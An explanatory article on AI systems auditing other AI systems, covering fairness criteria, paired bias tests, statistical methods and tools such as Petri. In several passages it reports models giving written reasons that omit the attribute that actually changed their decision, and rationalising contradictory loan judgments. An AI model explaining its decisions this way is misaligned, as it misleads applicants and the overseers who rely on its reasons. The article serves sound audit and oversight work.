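# Using one AI system to audit another for fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability

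## What it means for one AI system to audit another

An AI audit examines an AI system against stated requirements and produces a conclusion that others can use. Auditors have mostly been human, but since about 2022 researchers have given parts of the work to AI systems. These are usually language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write replies to the text they receive. The system that does the examining is called the AI auditor. The audited system is the one it examines, including the model, its instructions, its tools and the setting where people use it.

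Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a language model that takes each application as text and returns a decision with a paragraph of reasons. The bank's compliance officer asks a second language model whether the screener is fair, and gives it the screener's documentation, six months of the screener's logs and the ability to submit test applications.

An AI auditor first needs a specific criterion it can check, such as "two applications that differ only in the applicant's religion get the same decision", and then evidence of whether the audited system meets it. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran almost exactly this test in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 act as the loan officer on 2,500 synthetic applications and varied only a sentence about religious affiliation. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points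 more often. When the decision flipped, its written reasons cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval.

The AI auditor then has to interpret the result. Chance is a poor explanation, because a gap this large would occur by luck only about one time in a million. The auditor also needs to know whether real applications to this bank mention religion, which the logs should show. If the form has no place for it, the flaw is still real but may have affected almost nobody. The flaw matters a good deal more if applicants can explain in a free-text box that they work for a mosque or give a tenth of their income to a church. The auditor's conclusion on that one criterion, together with its support, is called a finding. The report to the compliance officer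 contains all the findings and lists what the AI auditor did not test.

### What counts as an audit

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with standards set beforehand. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, divide auditing into verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or analyses a system's properties. For example, checking the bank's statement that the screener never sees applicants' names would be verification, while measuring how religion affects the screener's decisions would be evaluation.

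A benchmark score establishes less than an audit does. A benchmark gives many systems the same fixed questions and scores each one. This helps a buyer compare models, but it doesn't settle whether a particular bank's screener, under that bank's instructions, meets a requirement. Even a perfect score means only that the system failed none of the questions in the set.

The line between auditing and live monitoring is less clear. *AudAgent* (2025) describes a tool that checks how AI agents handle data against privacy policies in real time, and calls this auditing. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also count ongoing monitoring as a form of audit. The practical difference is that a monitor raises an alert that somebody still has to interpret. Monitoring complements auditing because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, an audit conclusion can become misleading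 within days or weeks as the system changes, and monitoring is how people would notice.

Asking the screener whether it is fair is no audit at all. Its own account of its decisions mostly left out the sentence that had changed them. The same doubt applies to organisations: where a product team examines its own product, Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, would rather call the exercise an "evaluation" or "assurance". (A second copy of the screener's own model is a less obvious case of the same trouble, since it may have the same blind spots.)

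### The four principles

Fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability are broad principles that an auditor has to turn into criteria before checking anything. *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI*, in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, describes the first three.

- **Fairness** means that a system promotes equal access and avoids discriminatory impacts and the unfair biases that the law prohibits.
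- **Privacy** means that people develop and use the system in line with privacy and data protection rules, on data of good quality and integrity. A screener that repeated one applicant's income to another would fail it.
- **Transparency** means that the system's workings are traceable and explainable, that people know they are dealing with an AI system, that the organisation using it knows its capabilities and limits, and that those affected know their rights.
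- **Accountability** means that somebody answers for the system. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* places this duty on the organisations and individuals who develop, deploy or operate it, according to their roles, and expects them to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable.

Accountability differs from fairness, privacy and transparency because it concerns people and institutions more than a model's outputs. An auditor could send the bank's screener any number of test applications without learning who at the bank approved its instructions. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe accountability for AI systems that act in the world as the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. They argue that it requires auditability, meaning that someone can reconstruct what the system did.

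### Why a fairness statistic is not yet an answer

Software has computed fairness statistics for years without language models. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has done a bias audit within the past year. The audit must include impact ratios, which a spreadsheet can compute by dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If the loan screener approved 60% of one group and 45% of another, the second group's ratio would be 0.75.

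Someone still has to decide what goes into the spreadsheet. Cen and Alur list choices that the city's rules leave open: how to build test data when there are too few historical records, which statistical model to use to determine significance, and whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Two competent auditors could reach different results on the same tool without either making an arithmetic error. Someone also has to choose the measure, for instance whether to compare approval rates among all applicants or only among those who would have repaid.

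Whether a shift in a model's decisions is wrong also depends on context. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to describe a systematic shift in decisions, and leave open whether a given shift is wrong. In their hiring test, one model, QwQ-32B, accepted candidates with stronger Spanish 4 percentage points more often. That may be sensible for a job serving Spanish-speaking customers, but the same gap looks more like a stand-in for ethnicity when the job is a night shift in a warehouse.

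The cause of a gap also matters, partly because it determines the remedy. A ratio of 0.75 might arise because the screener responds to the group itself, because it responds to a postcode that correlates with the group, or because an older rule rejects some applications before the model sees them. Poorly chosen test cases might also produce it. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that an audit can overstate or understate the gap when the auditor's queries don't represent the people a system serves. A paired test, which changes one attribute and holds the rest fixed, can isolate the effect of the group itself, but an auditor needs logs or code to find the older rule.

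Reasoning lets an AI auditor choose a measure, consider the context and identify the cause of a disparity. It also introduces a danger that a spreadsheet doesn't have, because a language model can write a fluent justification for almost any disparity, including unjustified ones.

### Three jobs for the AI auditor

An AI auditor can propose what to test, judge the evidence, or write the conclusion, and a model that does one of these tasks well may do another badly.

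The loan experiment divided the audit among language models, a statistical test and people. One language model read 30 sample inputs per dataset, without seeing the tested model's responses, and proposed attributes that might sway a decision. Some of these, such as writing formality and English proficiency, revealed biases that earlier hand-made tests had not covered. Models then rewrote the applications and screened out rewrites that changed more than the intended attribute. Another model served as a model judge, which rates or classifies text against written instructions. It checked whether the attribute appeared as a justification in the tested model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. An ordinary significance test determined whether each effect was real, and people decided whether the bias was unacceptable.

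Dividing the work of an audit seems sensible, given how model judges perform when they have to do everything at once. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) had language models read the action logs of other AI systems and look for broken rules, and they often misclassified both violations and compliant behaviour. Results were better when the language model only stated which facts held at each step of the log, and a conventional program worked out whether the sequence broke a rule. Even small models in this narrower role beat large ones acting as judges.

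Some AI auditors are agents, meaning that they take actions and respond to the results instead of answering once. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) treats this as a matter of degree. A system that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions without approval between steps is strongly agentic, while one that scores an application for a human to decide on is barely agentic. The best-known auditing agent is probably the one in Petri, an open-source toolbox that Anthropic launched in October 2025. Petri's auditor model puts another model through simulated scenarios, and a separate judge model scores the transcripts.

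### What the auditor can see

An AI auditor's findings depend heavily on its access. The table sets out the main kinds for the loan screener.

| Access | What the AI auditor can do with it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Send invented applications and compare the decisions | Why the developers built it this way; what happened to past applicants |
| Documents | Compare stated purposes, data sources and limits with the rules | Whether the running system matches its description |
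| Logs | Reconstruct past decisions and changes to the system | Anything that nobody recorded |
| Code | Find rules outside the model, such as automatic rejections | How the trained model will treat a given application |
| Internals ("white-box") | Inspect the model's weights, the learned numbers that fix its behaviour, and its intermediate computations | What the developers intended |

Gray-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. It lets the auditor see more than the model's answers, such as the chain of thought or the probabilities behind each answer. Cen and Alur compare query access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. They hold that a meaningful audit requires at least query access, because models with the same training data or the same design can behave quite differently, so an auditor can learn how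 a particular model behaves only from the finished model.

Queries still miss a lot. Around 2017, one of Facebook's formulas for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally amplified emotional content. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have pushed the company to justify that choice or drop it.

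Giving an AI auditor everything available may not improve the audit, because extra material can evidently distract the auditor as well as inform it. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave a Petri auditor an outside codebase in some runs and transcripts of the target model's past behaviour in others. In some cases the auditor drew out less of the behaviour under study when it had the codebase, and the transcripts brought no convincing benefit. These were tests of misbehaviour, so the result may not carry over to other audit work, such as reading a bank's logs. An auditor with access to a record also may not know whether it is genuine, and this problem grows when the audited system wrote the record.

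### From human auditors to agents

People stayed in charge of audits that used the first tools of this kind. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdaTest++, in which a language model suggested test sentences while a person steered it with requests and marked each result as a pass, a fail or "not sure". Industry practitioners used it to audit two commercial systems, OpenAI's GPT-3 and a Microsoft tool that classifies the sentiment of text, and found failures across 26 topics. Some of those failures had received little attention before.

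Later that year, Magooda, Helyar and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) automated more of the process in *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms*. One model played the user and GPT-4 graded the replies, while human experts wrote the scenarios and defined the harms. People and GPT-4 both graded 266 answers from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to a source, and they gave the same grade 60% of the time. The team cautioned that a system with a defect rate of 0% has failed none of the current tests but could still cause harm in the world.

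Those two projects examined outputs, while CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, examined the organisation around the system. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) sets out 245 questions for people to answer under eight principles, including 32 on fairness and 57 on accountability. For a trial with eight research projects, the assessors cut the list to between three and five questions per principle to make it manageable. Each team had a 90-minute interview, then a second round some months later.

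Agents now carry out several of these steps, which people used to do by hand. According to Anthropic, Petri automates much of the work of building a test environment, running the model, reading the transcripts and adding up the results. Its auditor can invent tools for the target model, fake their results, and roll a conversation back to try another approach. Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A known weakness of the method is that an auditor that makes up a scenario from scratch can produce contrived situations and clues that reveal the test, so *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from transcripts of real coding sessions instead.

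The reasons for using AI to audit AI are mostly practical. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) notes that a thorough fairness audit of a language model takes many paid queries, and that the auditor has to repeat it as the system changes. Human testing is hard to scale, and qualified people are scarce. Brundage and colleagues list increasing the number of auditors rapidly, without a loss of quality, among the field's most urgent challenges. An AI auditor that could read every log entry at the bank every week would be worth having even if it were somewhat worse than a good human expert who comes once a year.

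How much worse is too much depends on whether an AI auditor can assess this particular principle with the access it has, and on what evidence would justify a bank, a regulator or a rejected applicant in trusting its finding. A good record on one kind of task doesn't answer either question for another kind. Petri tests for behaviour such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests, and success at finding such behaviour is weak evidence that a model can distinguish a lawful lending policy from an unlawful one.

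## Turning a principle into a criterion that can be checked

An AI auditor can't test whether a system is fair until someone has decided which groups to compare, what counts as harm, how to measure it, how big a gap to tolerate, and what unit to count over (for example, one job or loan product, or everything a company does).

Cen and Alur write a requirement as a quantity that must not rise above zero. For approval rates in two groups, that quantity is the gap minus a tolerance:

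|rate in group 1 − rate in group 2| − tolerance ≤ 0

With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, approval rates of 60% and 57% for two groups comply, but rates of 60% and 45% don't. Applying the formula requires naming the groups, the tolerance and the set of decisions that go into each rate. The choice of rate depends on the harm, which isn't part of the formula.

### Three measures and a worked example

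Suppose a medical screening tool flags people for follow-up tests. We write D = 1 if the tool flags a person, Y = 1 if the person is ill, and G for the person's group, a or b. Three measures of fairness are common, and the last two come from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016).

- **Demographic parity** requires the tool to flag the same share of each group: P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b).
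- **Equal opportunity** requires it to flag the same share of the ill people in each group: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b). This is the same as requiring equal false-negative rates, because the ill people it misses are simply the ones it doesn't flag.
- **Equalized odds** requires equal opportunity and also the same share of false alarms among healthy people: P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

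Suppose that each group has 500 members and the tool flags 100 people in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 500 | 500 |
| Ill | 100 | 50 |
| Flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Ill and flagged | 80 | 30 |
| Ill and missed | 20 | 20 |
| Healthy but flagged | 20 | 70 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 15.6% |

The tool satisfies demographic parity exactly, so an auditor who compared only selection rates would report no gap. But it misses 40% of the ill people in group B and 20% in group A. Group B also gets needless follow-up tests at about three times group A's rate.

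Hardt and colleagues warned that demographic parity lets a system choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another, provided the percentages match. They add that this can happen without ill intent if developers have little training data on one group. They also object that demographic parity can rule out a perfect system. If 20% of group A and 10% of group B are ill, a tool that flagged every ill person and nobody else would fail because it would flag the two groups at different rates.

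Demographic parity is still useful when outcome records are missing or suspect, because it is the only one of the three criteria that an auditor can compute without knowing who was really ill.

### Why no system can satisfy every measure

Suppose the developers fix the tool so that it catches 80% of ill people and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people in both groups. Equalized odds now holds. But the tool flags 20% of group A and 12.5% of group B, so demographic parity no longer holds.

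Better engineering can't remove this conflict. A group's selection rate is the share who are ill times the rate at which the tool flags ill people, plus the share who are healthy times the rate at which it flags healthy people. If those two flagging rates are the same in both groups, then

gap in selection = (difference in illness rates) × (rate of flagging the ill − rate of flagging the healthy)

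The gap here is 0.10 × 0.75, or 7.5 percentage points. It disappears only if the groups have the same rate of illness, or if the tool is worthless because it flags ill and healthy people at the same rate.

A similar conflict affects tools that give a score instead of a yes or no. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual illness rate among the people who receive it in every group. For example, about 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% turn out to be ill. A group's average calibrated score therefore equals its illness rate, so two groups with different illness rates can't have both calibrated scores and equal average scores, as *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) shows. Calibrated scores also generally fail equalized odds.

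*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) partly resolves the conflict between calibration and equal error rates by calibrating the score and separately requiring equal error rates for the decision based on it. The method worked on COMPAS, a tool that assesses criminal risk. Whoever writes a criterion should therefore state whether it applies to the score or the decision. This doesn't resolve the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds, because both can apply to the same decision. Someone has to choose between those by asking which mistake does the most harm. For a cancer screen, that is probably a missed cancer, which is a reason to choose equal opportunity.

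### The tolerance and the burden of proof

The 20-point gap in missed illness is based on 100 ill people in one group and 50 in the other. A standard significance test gives it a z-score of about 2.6, above the conventional cut-off of 1.96, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the hospital had handed over only a fifth of the records, with 20 ill people in one group, 10 in the other and 4 missed in each, the miss rates would still be 20% and 40%. But the z-score would fall to about 1.2, and the auditor could not rule out chance.

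This gives the audited organisation a reason to limit the records it provides. Cen and Alur trace the problem to the audit's starting presumption. If the auditor presumes that a system complies until the evidence shows otherwise, a lack of evidence favours the organisation. Under a presumption of non-compliance, the organisation has to supply enough evidence to show that the gap is within the tolerance. The tolerance then has to be above zero, since no finite sample can establish that a gap is exactly zero.

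They also point out that a significance test can reject a presumption but can't confirm one. An AI auditor's report therefore shouldn't present "no significant difference" as a finding of fairness.

### Right answers to the wrong question

An auditor can calculate everything correctly and still miss discrimination if the criterion specifies the wrong unit or the system is optimized for the wrong target.

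In hiring, US enforcement agencies use a "four-fifths rule", under which an impact ratio below 0.8 warrants scrutiny if the difference is statistically significant. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor pymetrics had screened them all with algorithms that score applicants on how they play online games. Overall, the algorithms recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. The vendor's own researchers had earlier reached the same conclusion.

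The results changed when the team analyzed each position separately. About 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions had received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 14.7%. In an interview for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana explained that a model might over-select a group for warehouse jobs and under-select it for finance jobs, making the average look balanced.

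Grouping positions by occupation mostly didn't help either. Across management jobs the ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, yet 14.7% of individual management positions failed. US guidelines define adverse impact job by job, so the position is the better unit here, even though it leaves fewer applicants in each comparison. Testing each position also requires hundreds of tests, and some positions will fail by chance. When Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this, the share of positions failing for Black applicants fell from 17.6% to 10.6%.

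"Discrimination" may be too strong a word for what the researchers found. Adverse impact can start an investigation, but it doesn't make an employer's conduct illegal, and the researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. The results also may not carry over to tools that read résumés. However, about 60% of applicants hadn't stated their race, which the researchers expect made their figures too low.

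The same data show a harm that comparing groups would not reveal. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, a higher share than independent decisions would produce. Detecting this requires data on each person's applications across many employers, which an auditor working for only one employer can't see.

The best-known case of a wrong target comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. At the hospital studied, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme. The software didn't use race, and it was unbiased by one reasonable test, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. At the median score, Black patients cost an average of $5,147 and White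 patients $4,995.

The software predicted cost, although the programme was for people with complex health needs. At the 97th percentile of predicted cost, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Spending on Black patients was about $1,800 a year lower than on White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending underestimated how ill Black patients were.

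Demographic parity would have wrongly suggested that the software favoured Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the cut-off. Equal opportunity would also have missed the bias against them if the auditor had defined Y = 1 as "expensive" instead of "ill". Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they had both the software's objective and medical records to check it against. An AI auditor with only the scores and the bills could not have found it.

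### Can an AI auditor propose the criterion?

One reason to let an AI auditor propose the criterion is a shortage of experts who can choose it. *Ablation Study of a Fairness Auditing Agentic System for Bias Mitigation* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes an "expertise bottleneck" in hospitals. Choosing a measure takes clinical judgment as well as statistics, because a missed cancer and an unnecessary caesarean are different kinds of harm. Few hospitals have teams with both skills, and a review can take months while the model stays in use.

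The team at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles built two agents and tried them on colorectal cancer in people under 50. The first agent summarised the known disparities in diagnosis and survival. The second used that summary to recommend fairness measures and sensitive attributes, which are the characteristics by which to compare patients.

The agents ran on three openly available language models: Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, and two versions of GPT-OSS, with 20 billion and 120 billion. Each model was tested in three configurations: alone, as an agent without access to outside documents, and as an agent that looked up relevant passages before answering. The first agent could search 39 articles on the disease, including 17 that didn't focus on disparities and were added as noise. The second could search a library of fairness measures. Each combination ran 100 times.

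To score an answer, the team compared it with one reference paragraph per task. Software turned both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculated how closely the two lists pointed in the same direction, with 1 as a perfect match. The mean scores were:

| Task | Model | Model alone | Agent without retrieval | Agent with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise disparities | Llama 8B | 0.775 | 0.754 | 0.802 |
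| | GPT-OSS 20B | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.788 | 0.792 | 0.830 |
| Recommend measures | Llama 8B | 0.605 | 0.596 | 0.686 |
| | GPT-OSS 20B | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.725 |
| | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.713 | 0.729 | 0.733 |

Retrieval significantly improved the summaries for all three models, but it clearly improved the recommendations only for the smallest. The configuration made no significant difference to the 20-billion-parameter model's recommendations. With the largest model, the agent with retrieval gave better recommendations than the model alone, but not better than the agent without retrieval. Ionescu and colleagues suggest that larger models have already learned the standard fairness measures in training.

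None of this shows that the recommendations were right. A paragraph that used the same vocabulary but recommended equal false-positive rates for the same patients would probably score well, even though it would ignore the missed cancers. A sound recommendation with unfamiliar reasoning might score badly. The researchers didn't score a deliberately wrong answer for comparison, so it is hard to know whether 0.73 is a good score.

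The reference paragraph is also an unreliable standard. The first author drafted it and one fairness researcher reviewed it. It recommends "equal opportunity, false negative rate parity, and equalized odds if feasible". For a yes-or-no prediction, the first two are the same requirement, so an answer that named only one of them would be just as good but would match the text less closely. The team acknowledge that similarity doesn't measure factual correctness, sound reasoning or clinical suitability. A more informative test would have several experts judge the recommendations without knowing their source, then apply the chosen measures to a real model with a known flaw.

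Still, people often choose fairness measures without much care. According to *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), practitioners lack an established process for choosing a measure. *I think this is fair* (2025) notes that AI experts often choose measures such as demographic parity because they are easy to implement and common in compliance work. When 26 people without that habit chose measures for a credit system, only six used the same one for every attribute. Some wanted to consider individual circumstances, which no comparison of group averages does. An AI auditor that listed several candidate measures, with a reason for each, could improve on an expert's default.

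Letting the auditing system make the final choice of criterion is harder to defend. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) compared how language models and people judged ways of dividing resources. Both ranked the notions of fairness in the same order, but the models applied them much more rigidly, almost always accepting the strictest standard and almost never its relaxed versions. How a question was posed also affected which notion the models applied, even when nobody had stated one. These weren't audits, but a bank that asks an auditing system "are we treating applicants equally?" might well get a different criterion from one that asks "are we rejecting good borrowers?"

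### The power test

In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue that there is a more basic problem than the choice of measure: institutions have usually decided what a system is for before an audit begins. An auditor who accepts that objective may certify an unequal policy. They call this risk "bias laundering", in which a political choice becomes a technical target, passes a technical check and is then presented to the public with the authority of an audit.

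They want every consequential audit to answer four questions: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits and who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. To answer the first, the institution would have to name its proxies and the alternatives it considered. They also want affected communities to have a say in the objective before deployment.

Their main example is the health-cost software, and they overstate it slightly. They write that a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a new algorithm to predict chronic conditions, Black patients made up 26.7% of the top group, against 14.1% for a comparable algorithm that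 predicted cost. That is still nearly double, so the objection still holds.

The example also shows that an audit can examine a system's objective, given the right evidence. An AI auditor could reasonably check what the system predicts, compare that with its stated purpose and list other possible targets. But it can't supply the authority to choose between those targets, or to decide that the decision shouldn't be automated at all. Human auditors have the same limit, but cheap AI audits could make the problem worse if institutions start treating a stream of passing results as a substitute for making those choices.

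It makes sense for the AI auditor to propose groups, harms and measures, and for a named person to choose among them and record the reasons. Applicants or their representatives should be able to challenge that choice before testing starts, because someone who has already seen the results can choose a criterion that the audited system meets.

### A criterion for the loan screener

Equal opportunity seems the natural measure for a lender, because it gives everyone who would repay the same chance of a loan. Unfortunately, the bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Demographic parity would require knowing applicants' religions, which the bank may not record. A paired test on religion needs neither. The compliance officer might therefore approve this criterion:

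| Element | Entry for the loan screener |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approval or rejection of a personal loan by the current version of the screener |
| Groups | Applicants who mention a minority religion, and applicants who mention the majority religion |
| Harm | The screener refuses someone a loan because of their religion |
| Measures | (1) The difference in approval rates between the two versions of the same applications. (2) The share of pairs with different decisions, minus the share that differ when the auditor submits an identical application twice |
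| Tolerance | 2 percentage points on each measure, including the margin of error at 95% confidence |
| Unit | Each loan product separately, with a new test for every new version |
| Evidence | 2,500 past applications per product, without names, each in two versions plus an identical repeat |
| Presumption | The screener fails until the evidence shows that it is within the tolerance |
| Target | Likelihood of repayment; the bank's credit committee records why it chose this and what else it considered |
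| Who chose | The AI auditor proposed the groups and measures; the compliance officer approved them before testing |
| Not covered | Indirect effects, such as those of postcodes; rejections before the model sees an application; whether likelihood of repayment is the right target |

The tolerance sets the size of effect that the test must be able to rule out. It doesn't permit the bank to discriminate below that size, and any pair with different decisions is still worth examining.

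The second measure detects harm to individuals that averages can hide. Suppose that 100 of the 2,500 pairs get different decisions, 50 in each direction. The approval rates are identical, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so the screener passes on the first measure. But if the screener always gives the same answer to an identical application, religion changed the outcome in all 100 pairs, which is 4% of the 2,500, so it fails on the second.

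## Testing another system for unfair treatment

The loan screener's criterion covers religion because somebody thought to include it. An AI auditor can also search for attributes that nobody at the bank suspected, and the religion result came from such a search. Arcuschin and colleagues ran it with only query access to seven language models, on three tasks: choosing job candidates to interview (1,336 résumés), approving loans (2,500 synthetic applications) and admitting students to a university (1,500 synthetic applications).

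### From sample applications to paired tests

The search began with a small, varied sample of each dataset. Software sorted the dataset into ten groups of similar applications and took three from each group. OpenAI's o3 read those 30 applications and listed attributes that might sway a biased human evaluator. For each attribute, it wrote one instruction for making the attribute more prominent and another for making it less prominent. After duplicates were removed, there were 257 attributes for hiring, 191 for loans and 108 for admissions.

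A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then wrote two versions of each application for each attribute. Gender was easier to isolate than other attributes because the model could often change just a name and a pronoun. When GPT-4.1-mini replaced a prestigious university with a community college, it often replaced a bachelor's degree with an associate degree too. When it shortened a résumé, it cut accomplishments. An employer could reasonably prefer the stronger résumé in either case, so a different decision on the two versions would not show that prestige or length had caused it.

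A model judge, GPT-5.2, checked for unintended differences like these. It rated up to 100 pairs per attribute from 1 to 5 and kept an attribute if at least three-quarters of its pairs scored 4 or 5. It removed 42% of the attributes overall and 65% of those for hiring. One of the researchers rated 75 pairs and came within one point of the judge on 80% of them. This is a loose measure of agreement, because a one-point difference can decide whether a pair passes.

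The tested model then decided on both versions, and another judge, GPT-5-mini, checked whether the model had cited the attribute as a reason. Because the researchers were looking for influences that models don't disclose, they discarded any attribute that a model cited in more than 30% of its ordinary decisions, or in more than 30% of the responses where its decision flipped.

An auditor testing for fairness should also keep the influences that the model discloses. In a follow-up hiring test, good English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 percentage points, several times the largest effect that the pipeline kept in the three main tasks. The pipeline discarded it because the model cited it in 79% of responses. Good English may be a fair requirement for some jobs, but when a model rejects an applicant for a bad reason, disclosing that reason does not make the applicant better off.

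### Counting the flips

An auditor could test a loan screener on 2,000 pairs of applications, where one version in each pair has some attribute and the other doesn't. Say the screener approves only the version with the attribute in 90 pairs, approves only the version without it in 50, and makes the same decision on both versions in the other 1,860. The attribute then raises the approval rate by (90 − 50) / 2,000, or 2 percentage points.

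McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues used, considers only the 140 flips. If the attribute made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 70 would go in each direction. The test statistic measures how far the actual split is from that:

(90 − 50)² / (90 + 50) = 1,600 / 140 ≈ 11.4

Chance alone would produce a statistic at least this large about 7 times in 10,000, so p is about 0.0007.

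Whether that result is convincing depends on how many other attributes the auditor tested. An auditor who tests 100 irrelevant attributes at the usual threshold of 0.05 should expect about five false alarms. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold by dividing 0.05 by the number of attributes tested. The result passes if the auditor tested 40 attributes, which gives a threshold of 0.00125, but fails if the auditor tested 100, which lowers it to 0.0005.

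The screener behaves identically in both cases. The correction guards against false alarms when an auditor tests many attributes, but it doesn't measure how serious an effect is. If a result narrowly misses the corrected threshold, the auditor can gather new applications and test that attribute alone, at a threshold of 0.05.

If the attribute were religion, the result would also fail the bank's criterion, however many other attributes the auditor had tested. The 95% margin of error is about 1.2 points, so the true effect could plausibly be as large as 3.2 points, but the criterion requires evidence that it is no larger than 2. The same data can be too weak both to establish an effect in a search and to rule out a large one, as the criterion requires.

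The correction for multiple comparisons has to count every attribute tested, including those the auditor later abandoned. This matters more for an AI auditor than for a human one, because an AI can easily run hundreds of tests and report only the striking results. If the auditor lists every attribute it tested, readers can check the significance threshold.

Checking the results repeatedly during a test also creates false alarms, since the test can end on an early fluke. Arcuschin and colleagues started with 200 pairs, doubled the number at each stage, and required much stronger evidence early on. After a quarter of the inputs, for example, the z-score had to be twice as high as at the end. They also dropped an attribute once its simulated chance of reaching significance fell below 1%.

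These two rules cut the cost by about a third. The whole study cost $5,043 in model usage fees, including $1.19 to propose the attributes. The researchers estimate that testing one model with 100 attributes and 1,000 applications would cost $80 to $200 for preparing the pairs and $10 to $350 for running the test.

### What the search found

The table shows the effects that the models mostly didn't disclose.

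| Task | What raised the chance of acceptance | Models affected, out of 7 | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Being a woman | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| | A name or affiliation associated with Black people | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| | Better Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Being a woman | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| | Belonging to a racial or ethnic minority | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| | Belonging to a minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
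| | Better English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| | A formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | Being a woman | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| | Belonging to a racial or ethnic minority | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured the minority group. An auditor who tested only for discrimination against women and minorities would have reported no gender or race bias. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for older biases, though they have no direct evidence of this. They used a single job description, for a software engineer, so the hiring results don't show whether the models would favour women for a nursing job. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

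In one pair of applications, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed a 55-year-old janitor with an income of $156,564 who wanted a loan for a motorcycle. When the application described the applicant as Caucasian, the model treated the income as a sign of possible fraud and rejected the loan. When it described the applicant as African American, the model treated the income as strong and approved the loan.

A single search that finds no unfair treatment is weak evidence that a system is fair. With 1,600 pairs, a fifth of which flip, and a threshold of 0.001, an effect has to be about 4.6 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The researchers also repeated the loan search five times on one model, Gemma 3 12B, and found the gender effect every time but the effect of minority ethnicity only twice. No effect changed direction between runs.

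A third of the study's 95% confidence intervals include zero, which is odd for effects that passed a much stricter test. This is probably because the intervals treat the two sets of decisions as independent samples, while McNemar's test uses the pairing. An auditor should calculate the interval from the pairs, as in the example of the 140 flips.

### When a shift is unfair

Arcuschin and colleagues describe a detected attribute as "a candidate for downstream audit, not as a finding of discrimination". Many attributes ought to change a decision. For example, a lender should consider an applicant's debts, so a test that varied the debt-to-income ratio would change many lending decisions.

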